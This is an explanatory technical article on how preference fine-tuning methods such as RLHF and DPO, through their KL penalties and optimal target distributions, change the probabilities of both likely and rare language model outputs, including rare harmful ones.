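# Whether preference fine-tuning shapes a language model's whole output distribution or only its most likely outputs

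## What an output distribution is and how preference training changes it

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every text that could follow a given prompt. Together, these probabilities are the model's output distribution for that prompt, and the answer a user sees is usually one random draw from it. Developers first train the model to predict text from the web and other sources, then adjust it in several further stages. One of these, preference fine-tuning, uses judgements about which of two responses is better. It is a large part of why chatbots answer politely, format their answers and refuse some requests. It is less clear how far its effects extend to unlikely responses. The training might change the probability of every response, common and rare alike, or it might rearrange the responses the model gives most of the time and leave the rest much as they were.

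Rare outputs matter because language models receive so many queries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put the number at billions a day and work through a smaller case, in which a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. The model would then produce one harmful output a day on average, with about a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. A developer who samples a few hundred responses before release will almost certainly see none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly contrast a small beta test, in which every response is safe, with a deployment that processes billions of requests.

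### From tokens to responses

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. At each position it computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

The software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in view:

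$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

An exponential is never zero, so every possible response has some probability, however small. The full distribution is too large to write out. Aboulalaâ (2026) calculates in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens. One can only compute the probability of a particular text or draw samples.

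"Most likely" can describe a first token, a whole response or a kind of response, and these can differ even in a tiny distribution. Suppose a prompt asks for a dog's name. The first token is "Maybe" with probability 0.6 or "Rex" with probability 0.4. After "Maybe", the model adds "Luna" (0.4), "Milo" (0.3) or "Bella" (0.3) and stops. After "Rex", it stops immediately with probability 0.9. The most likely first token is "Maybe", and 60% of users will get a response that starts with it. But the most likely whole response is "Rex", with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for "Maybe Luna". Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, produces "Maybe Luna" instead of the most likely response.

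Statisticians call the single most likely outcome the mode. Writers on language models also use the word loosely for a cluster of similar, likely responses, such as the "Maybe" group. The two meanings differ greatly in practice, because the single most likely response may hardly ever occur. If a very confident model gives the leading token a probability of 0.9 at every step, a hundred-token response made up only of leading tokens has a probability of 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. If the leading token's probability is 0.45, as in Aboulalaâ's example, the probability falls to about one in 270 after only seven tokens.

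*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses a biased coin, which lands heads 70% of the time, to show how much probability lies outside the most likely sequence. In ten flips, the most likely sequence is ten heads, with a probability of 2.8%. Any particular sequence of seven heads and three tails has a probability of only 0.22%, but there are 120 such sequences, and together they hold 27%. These sequences belong to what information theorists call the typical set, the sequences whose log-probability per symbol is close to the average. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) gives the formal result that the typical set's share of the probability approaches 100% as sequences get longer.

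In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used an exact search to find the most likely response to each of 1,000 prompts. For LLaMA-7B, a model with pretraining only, that response was empty on 70.7% of prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions and answers, it was empty on 16% and 7.7%. These are small, old models, but the explanation does not depend on size. A scientific paper might have 2^100 acceptable abstracts, each with so little probability that a bad output with a one-in-a-trillion chance is more likely than any of them, even though a sampler would produce it only once in a trillion draws. Taken literally, a claim that training fixes "the mode" may concern an output that nobody ever sees, so the claims worth testing are about clusters of similar outputs.

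The tail of an output distribution is the set of responses that each have very low probability. Nearly every long response fits this definition, including ordinary ones, so a low probability doesn't by itself make a response unusual. In the sense that matters for safety, an output is rare when it belongs to a kind of response that has little total probability, such as compliance with a request the model nearly always refuses.

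### Temperature and other sampling settings

Sampling settings can change the distribution that training produces before users sample from it. Temperature (T) raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The order of the tokens stays the same, and as T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Many systems also apply top-p truncation, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95 and discards the rest.

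According to Aboulalaâ, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs default to a temperature of 1, DeepSeek reports 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, and several frontier models now reject any setting other than the default. Only sampling at temperature 1 without truncation draws from the distribution as the model defines it. Counting rare outputs under other settings measures a different distribution, and top-p can remove those outputs entirely.

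### From the base model to preference pairs

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the probability it assigns to each next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same next-token training to curated prompts and responses, after which the model replies that the capital is Paris.

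Preference fine-tuning usually starts from this supervised model. In the pipeline that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, the supervised model generates two responses to each prompt and human labellers mark the one they prefer. (In many of today's public datasets, Lambert notes, another language model does the marking.) The usual way to turn such verdicts into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

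$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one response scores one point higher than the other, labellers choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, they choose it 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change these percentages. Developers assume this relationship when they fit a reward model to the pairs. The reward model is typically a copy of the supervised model with an extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and response.

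### RLHF and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model under training, which the literature calls the policy, generates responses; the reward model scores them; and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

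where D is a set of prompts. The reward term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The KL term charges the policy for departing from π_ref, a frozen reference model, and β sets the price: a small β lets reward dominate. With no penalty at all, the best possible policy would put all its probability on whatever response scores highest. With one, the best possible policy is a reweighted version of the reference model.

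KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the weights in the sum come from whichever distribution is listed first. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and training changes their probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% under the reference model to 90%, 9% and 1% under the policy. Using natural logarithms, the divergences in the two directions are as follows.

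| Response | Policy | Reference | Term in KL(policy ‖ reference) | Term in KL(reference ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.365 | −0.243 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.30 | −0.108 | +0.361 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.023 | +0.230 |
| Sum | | | 0.234 | 0.348 |

The RLHF penalty is the reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ reference), which averages over the policy's own samples. The forward KL, KL(reference ‖ policy), averages over the reference model's samples instead. Response C lost nine-tenths of its probability, which has little effect on the reverse KL but a large effect on the forward KL. This difference is why textbooks call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise a forward KL, with the distribution of the training text as the first argument.

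### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues show that the reward for which a given policy would be optimal equals β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula only differences count, so the shared term cancels and leaves a loss on the preference pairs alone. With ρ(y) for the ratio π/π_ref at response y, the factor by which training has changed that response's probability, the loss is

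$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Training begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then at β = 0.1 the loss on that pair falls to 0.626. The loss for each pair includes only those two responses. Training affects the probabilities of all other responses indirectly, because every response depends on the same parameters.

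### The reference model is usually not the base model

The literature does not define π_ref consistently. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call it a pretrained model in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Rafailov and colleagues use "base reference policy" to mean the supervised model. When no supervised model is available, they fit a model to the preferred responses and use that as the reference. Lambert is more exact, saying that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

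The penalty ties the policy to the reference model, which supervised fine-tuning has already moved away from the base model. The drop in empty modes from 70.7% for LLaMA to 16% for Alpaca, without any preference training, suggests how much supervised fine-tuning can change a model. So even if a policy's rare outputs resemble the reference model's, they may not resemble the base model's. Showing that unlikely outputs are still "pretraining-like" requires comparing them with the base model's.

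With current training recipes, the differences between a released model and its base model have many causes, which makes the effect of preference fine-tuning harder to isolate. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert describes, used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with automatically checkable answers. Leading commercial models go through many more rounds, and some developers now train several specialist models and distil them into one. To isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, researchers need checkpoints from just before and just after that stage, which in practice means using open models.

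### Three questions in one

Whether preference fine-tuning shapes the whole distribution could be a question about the training objective. That question has a mathematical answer, because the objective has an exact optimum, the target distribution, which sets the probability of rare responses as well as common ones.

A real training run, however, takes a limited number of steps on a limited number of samples, so it may stop well short of the optimum. Korbak and colleagues distinguish defining a target distribution from approximating it, and point out that either step can fail without the other. An objective might constrain the probability of every possible response, for example, while training on it barely changes most of those probabilities.

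Only measurement can show how trained models behave, and measuring rare outputs takes many samples. If a thousand samples contain no harmful responses, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At a million queries a day, that rate would produce 3,000 harmful responses daily.

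## The distribution that the RLHF objective asks for

The target distribution is the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, and deriving it takes a few lines of algebra. The formulas below omit the prompt x because the optimum for each prompt does not depend on the others.

### Reward without a penalty

Suppose β is zero, so that only the average reward counts. Moving probability from a lower-scoring response to the top-scoring one always raises the average, so the best policy gives the top-scoring response a probability of 1. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. The optimal model would have a single answer even if r captured human preferences perfectly, and more thorough sampling would not change that. They cite work on translation, summarisation, story generation and other tasks in which maximising reward made a model's text less fluent and less varied.

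If several responses tie for the top score, they satisfy the objective equally well. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines the extreme case, in which an automatic checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to incorrect ones. A model that always repeats one correct answer then scores as well as one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers.

This case matters in practice because some developers of reasoning models drop the KL penalty. *Ring-Zero* (2026), on reinforcement learning at the trillion-parameter scale, compares runs with and without it. Training was stable with the penalty, but without it entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. Because the reward fell, the failed run is better evidence of instability than of a model reaching the one-answer optimum.

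### The optimum with a penalty

When β is positive, both terms of the objective fit into a single sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The last denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z, fixes that:

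$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Putting Zπ* back into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the target distribution.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus. At the optimum, r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response. This means that a high-scoring response gains probability until the extra penalty cancels the extra reward.

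The table shows the target for three responses with reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Target, β = 2 | Target, β = 0.5 | Target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60% | 51.9% | 21.2% | 0.009% |
| B | 2 | 30% | 42.8% | 78.3% | 99.99% |
| C | 0 | 10% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0.00000007% |

With a large β the target stays close to the reference model, and as β shrinks it approaches the one-answer optimum.

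The equation for J also applies to policies that do not match the target π*. Of all the policies a given network can represent, the one with the highest J has the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). Dymetman therefore treats the training as an attempt to match a particular distribution, although it is usually described as reward maximisation with a penalty. KL(π ‖ π*) is a reverse KL, like the penalty, and a forward-KL penalty would have a different optimum. For DPO, r in the target is the reward that best fits the preference pairs.

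### The reference as prior, the reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues point out that π* has the form of a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by how well that possibility accounts for the evidence, and rescales the results to sum to one. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence term, and π* is the posterior.

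Their appendix shows a case where the analogy is exact. If rewards are never positive, exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. If r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the target is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A smaller β gives the same evidence more weight. At β = 0.1, the factor applied to the reference model's probability is the tenth power of the probability that the text is inoffensive, as if ten independent judges all had to find it inoffensive.

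In the Bayesian account, the KL penalty supplies the prior to be updated, as well as slowing the policy's drift. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, splits the penalty into a bonus for text that the reference model finds likely, which keeps the output fluent, and a bonus for text that the policy itself finds unlikely, which keeps it varied. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian account has gaps. They could not explain why average reward in earlier RLHF experiments rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model.

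### Comparing two outputs

Z is a sum over every possible text, far too many to compute. It cancels, however, in the ratio of any two responses a and b:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

In Bayesian terms, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the strength of the evidence.

The exponential depends only on the reward, so a response with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference model gets the same multiplier as a common response with the same reward. The objective therefore reweights every output, including those in the tail. Responses with a reward above β log Z gain probability, and those below it lose some. In the β = 0.5 column of the table, the threshold is 1.52, so only B gains.

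The multiplier is never zero as long as rewards are finite, so no output becomes impossible. Huang, in *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model*, writes that preference tuning "shrinks, but not truncates" unwanted outputs, and finds this worrying. The size of the risk depends on β and the range of rewards. If all rewards lie within a range R, no response's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(R/β). At β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000 for a range of one point and about 10^43 for a range of ten. An output made 10^43 times rarer will never appear in practice, so a non-zero probability is not much of a danger by itself.

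Huang's more practical point is that the rate of harmful responses still depends on the prompt. Suppose the reward gap between harmful and harmless responses is large enough to cut the odds of a harmful response by a factor of a million. If the two kinds of response are equally likely under the reference model, the target distribution produces a harmful one about once in a million samples. If another prompt makes harmful responses a thousand times as likely as harmless ones under the reference model, the target produces a harmful one about once in a thousand samples.

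When two responses have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their probability ratio is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states the general result that the target keeps the reference model's conditional distribution within each reward level. For example, if the reference model uses one wording of a refusal three times as often as another and the reward model scores them equally, the target keeps the three-to-one ratio. Likewise, if a group of harmful responses all receive the same low reward, the target lowers the group's total probability but keeps the proportions within it.

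Part of the output distribution is therefore inherited, in that responses with equal reward keep the relative proportions they had in the reference model. This holds for common and rare responses alike, because it depends only on their rewards being equal. The reference model's proportions need not match the base model's.

A reward model that outputs a continuous score rarely gives two responses exactly the same reward. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.01 changes the ratio of two responses' probabilities by about 11%, a gap of 0.1 changes it by a factor of 2.7, and a gap of 0.5 by a factor of 148. The optimal policy therefore approximately inherits the reference model's ratios among responses whose rewards differ by much less than β, but the approximation quickly breaks down for larger gaps.

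### How a modest preference becomes a near-certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what the target does when people disagree. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer answer a to answer b, and the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the exponential of the reward gap equals the odds of preference, which are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The target raises these odds to the power 1/β:

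$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = 4^{1/\beta} = 4^{10} \approx 1{,}050{,}000 \quad \text{at } \beta = 0.1$$

For an 80/20 preference split, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the majority answer about 99.9999% of the time. At β = 1 it would reproduce the 80/20 split. A 55/45 split becomes 88/12 at β = 0.1. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.01, the odds in favor of the majority answer for an 80/20 split are about 10^60 to one.

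To cut an unwanted output's odds against an alternative by a factor of a million, exp(gap/β) must equal a million, so the reward gap must be β ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. At β = 0.1 the gap is 1.38 points, which again means labellers would choose the better response about 80% of the time. At β = 0.01 it is 0.138 points, and they would choose the better response only 53% of the time. With settings like these, maximizing the objective means drastically suppressing outputs that the reward model scores only slightly lower.

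Whether this amplification is a fault depends on why the labellers disagreed. On a question of opinion, it nearly erases the minority view. Slocum and colleagues note that if the disagreement is mostly labelling error, amplification works like a majority vote and removes noise. They attribute the amplification to the single coefficient β, which controls both variety and closeness to the reference model, and propose separate weights for the two.

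The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. It also depends on the reference model. In Dymetman's pass-or-fail setting, a target that is correct 90% of the time requires a β of 0.23 if the reference model is correct 10% of the time, but 0.45 if the reference model is correct half the time.

### Removing outputs outright

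Some requirements are absolute. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word but may otherwise behave normally. A hard filter expresses this directly:

$$\pi_{\text{filter}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, b(y)}{Z}$$

where b(y) is 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for a banned one. Banned outputs now have a probability of exactly zero, and the others keep their reference proportions. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, adopt this as an explicit target for training models to write mathematical proofs, with a proof checker supplying b. Z is then simply the share of the reference model's outputs that pass. One can sample from the filtered distribution without any training by discarding failures and trying again, but this takes 1/Z attempts on average, or a thousand if one output in a thousand passes.

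Dymetman compares possible policies on a toy problem with five outputs, of which only the first three are valid. The reference model gives the five outputs probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. Filtering out the invalid outputs changes these to 20%, 44%, 36%, 0% and 0%. The KL-penalised target, with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest, gives the two invalid outputs a combined probability of 12% at β = 0.5 and 0.005% at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, this target converges to the filtered distribution. Dymetman shows that the filtered distribution is the closest to the reference model of all distributions that produce only valid outputs.

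With pass-or-fail rewards, valid outputs keep their reference proportions in the target distribution at every positive β, so a small β does not make them less varied. A trained model that concentrates on a few correct answers therefore does not match the target distribution. With graded rewards, the target itself narrows towards the top-scoring outputs as β shrinks.

In the RLHF formula, the filter corresponds to a reward of minus infinity for every banned output. Reward models do not give such scores, and a softmax model could not assign a probability of exactly zero even if they did. A system that must never return a banned output therefore has to check its outputs after generating them.

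### Rewards for outputs nobody rated

A network may be unable to represent the target distribution, and the formula doesn't constrain anything until the rewards are fixed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that for practically any two language models, there is some reward for which the second is the optimal fine-tuned version of the first. In the earlier example, training moved responses A, B and C from 60%, 30% and 10% to 90%, 9% and 1%. That result is exactly optimal if A outscores B by 1.61β and C by 2.71β. Whether the target makes a rare harmful response rarer therefore depends entirely on the score that response receives.

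For rare responses, that score is usually an extrapolation, because labellers typically compare samples from the supervised model and so seldom see the kinds of response it rarely produces. The ratio formula then exponentiates the reward model's errors. At β = 0.1, scoring an output one point too high multiplies its odds by about 22,000. *GARDO* (2025), which applies the formula to image generators, notes that if the reward model ranks a worse output above a better one, the optimum can favour the worse one.

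Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten leading open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies hold roughly 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, including fragments of words and computer code that hardly any labeller can have rated as answers. Rankings differed widely between reward models, even between some from the same developer, and the models tended to overvalue frequent tokens.

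Part of the disagreement came from pretraining. One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues (2026) found matching differences in the pretrained Gemma and Llama models, and reproduced the effect by training their own reward models on identical data. Pretraining can thus affect the target distribution through r as well as through π_ref, and a response can gain or lose probability because of a preference no labeller expressed.

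## What the direction of the KL divergence changes

RLHF uses reverse KL, which textbooks call mode-seeking, but this does not establish that RLHF shapes only a model's most likely outputs. The textbook picture suits language models poorly, and the inference treats two different divergences as one.

### One bell curve and two peaks

Suppose a target distribution has two equal peaks, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −3 and +3. The model being trained can only be a single bell curve, so it can't match the target exactly. The direction of the KL divergence determines which errors count most in choosing the closest fit.

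Forward KL averages over the target's samples. A curve on the right-hand peak would give almost no probability to half of those samples, and the logarithm turns that into a very large penalty. The best fit has the same mean as the whole target, 0, and the same standard deviation, about 3.2. It covers both peaks but is highest in the valley between them, where its density is about 28 times the target's.

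Reverse KL averages over the model's own samples, so it penalizes a missed peak much less than samples in the valley between the peaks. The best fit covers one peak and misses the other, which gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. This is why reverse KL is called "mode-seeking", while forward KL is called "mass-covering".

Both results arise because a single bell curve can't match a target with two peaks. If a model can match the target exactly, both divergences fall to zero at the same distribution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows this by fitting a second model with a separate adjustable probability for every outcome, which recovers both peaks whichever direction is used. A language model is much closer to this second model, since it can give "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each without putting any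 on answers in between. It still can't represent every distribution over long texts, and real training stops short of the optimum. The direction may therefore matter in practice, though the bell curve example is a poor guide to its effect.

### The penalty and the distance to the target

RLHF involves two KL divergences, which are easy to confuse because both are reverse KLs in standard RLHF. Developers add the first, KL(π ‖ π_ref), as a penalty on divergence from the reference model. Training on the penalised reward minimises the second, KL(π ‖ π*), which is the divergence from the target distribution. Lambert also separates the penalty from the shape of the optimisation in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training.

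Switching to a forward-KL penalty changes the target, but GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward, training with this penalty doesn't minimise the forward KL to any fixed distribution. Minimising the forward KL to π* would require supervised training on samples from π*, which developers cannot draw directly. Some methods approximate this by sampling many responses and training on those with high rewards.

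| Training method | Penalty towards the reference | Divergence from a fixed target that training minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Reverse KL | Reverse KL |
| The same with a forward-KL penalty | Forward KL | Neither |
| Supervised training on samples from π* | None | Forward KL |

Software can also reverse the direction of the penalty unintentionally. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, estimates the penalty from sampled tokens with the formula w − 1 − log w, where w is π_ref/π. Averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, this formula equals the reverse KL. But training differentiates the formula at the sampled tokens and ignores how the update changes which tokens the policy samples. Zhang and Ba (2026) show in *EMA Policy Gradient* that the gradient of −log w then averages to zero, leaving the gradient of the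 forward KL. A system documented as using a reverse-KL penalty may therefore have been trained with a forward one.

Many recent recipes have no KL penalty in either direction. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and Kimi K3 has no reference model. In the TMax recipe for agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version omits it.

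### When the best possible policy has one peak

GX-Chen and colleagues find that, under common settings, the result would not be varied even if training reached the target exactly. They call a target multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability, and reinforcement learning can fail to meet this standard in two ways.

A small β amplifies small differences in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a commonly used β, at which a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the lower one by about 10^43. Answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, so a correct answer that starts out 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer at any β.

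When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, exactly one value of β makes two responses equally likely:

$$\beta = \frac{r(b) - r(a)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

In one example, response a has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while response b has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The target distribution makes them equally likely at β = 0.132. It gives b about 0.8 times the probability of a at β = 0.15, about 1.8 times at β = 0.1, and ten billion times at β = 0.01. A developer who wanted both answers would have to choose β from a narrow range, and another pair of answers would need a different range.

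Collapse can therefore be the correct solution to the problem that developers set, whatever algorithm they use. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximising average reward pushes models towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that training favours outcomes in proportion to their reward. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, in contrast, attributes the problem to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL, which reinforces the first good solution that training finds, and approximates a forward KL instead.

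Part of the disagreement is about what "mode collapse" means. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but the proof shows only that every output keeps a non-zero probability. That can be true even when one response has a probability of 99.99%.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. It picks a threshold for a good response and, among the good responses in a batch, finds the one that the reference model considers most likely, the anchor z. Every good response y then receives the reward

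$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

The bonus exactly offsets the higher probability the reference model gives z, so the target gives all good responses the same probability. If the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 30% and 2%, then at β = 0.1 the rarer one gets a reward bonus of 0.27. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards.

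In a first test, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model was rewarded for producing either "1" or "2" in the right format. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single answer, at every β tried. Most of these runs, but not all, settled on "1", the likelier answer at the start. With MARA, many runs produced the two answers almost equally often. In theory, training with ordinary rewards should preserve the starting ratio between "1" and "2" when both earn the same reward. The target therefore can't explain the complete loss of one answer or a switch to the rarer one, so the training process must have contributed.

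A second test, closer to preference fine-tuning, used creative prompts and a learned reward model. The rewards below come from a different reward model than the one used in training.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Reward on test prompts | Distinct answers per prompt | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO (a similar algorithm) | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
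| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so only the forward-KL version shows a clear gain in distinct answers. Semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning, did not recover, possibly because MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts, so an idea with a hundred acceptable wordings still gets a hundred times the probability of an idea with one. On two drug-discovery tasks, where a model proposes molecules, MARA raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 and from 5,433 to 5,635.

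### What a forward-KL penalty does to the tail

The optimum under a forward-KL penalty has a different shape from π*. Without the terms that don't depend on the policy, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) + \beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \log \pi(y)$$

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave the objective unchanged. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore equal the same constant λ for every response:

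$$r(y) + \beta\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} = \lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

The constant λ must exceed the highest reward and is set so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards again keep their reference proportions. However, the reward now enters through a fraction rather than the exponential of the reverse-KL optimum, which greatly affects the probabilities of bad outputs.

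Suppose β = 1 and nearly all of the reference model's probability lies on responses with a reward of 0. Those responses must keep roughly the probability they had, so λ is about 1. A response with a reward of −10 then keeps 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, of its reference probability. Under a reverse-KL penalty, it keeps e^(−10), or about 0.005%. The table shows the same comparison for other gaps between the ordinary reward and the bad response's reward.

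| Reward gap divided by β | Share kept, forward-KL penalty | Share kept, reverse-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 1% | 4 × 10^(−42)% |

At β = 0.1, cutting a response's probability by a factor of a million takes a reward gap of 1.38 points under a reverse-KL penalty, but about 100,000 points under a forward-KL penalty. The forward-KL penalty rises so steeply as a response's probability approaches zero that only an extreme reward gap can push the probability much lower.

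A penalty that covers more of the reference distribution can therefore preserve more of its unwanted tail. It protects rare useful responses and rare harmful ones equally, so only their rewards separate them. If a developer wants a harmful kind of response to become a million times rarer, the supposedly mode-seeking penalty is more suitable because it allows larger reductions in the probability of rare responses.

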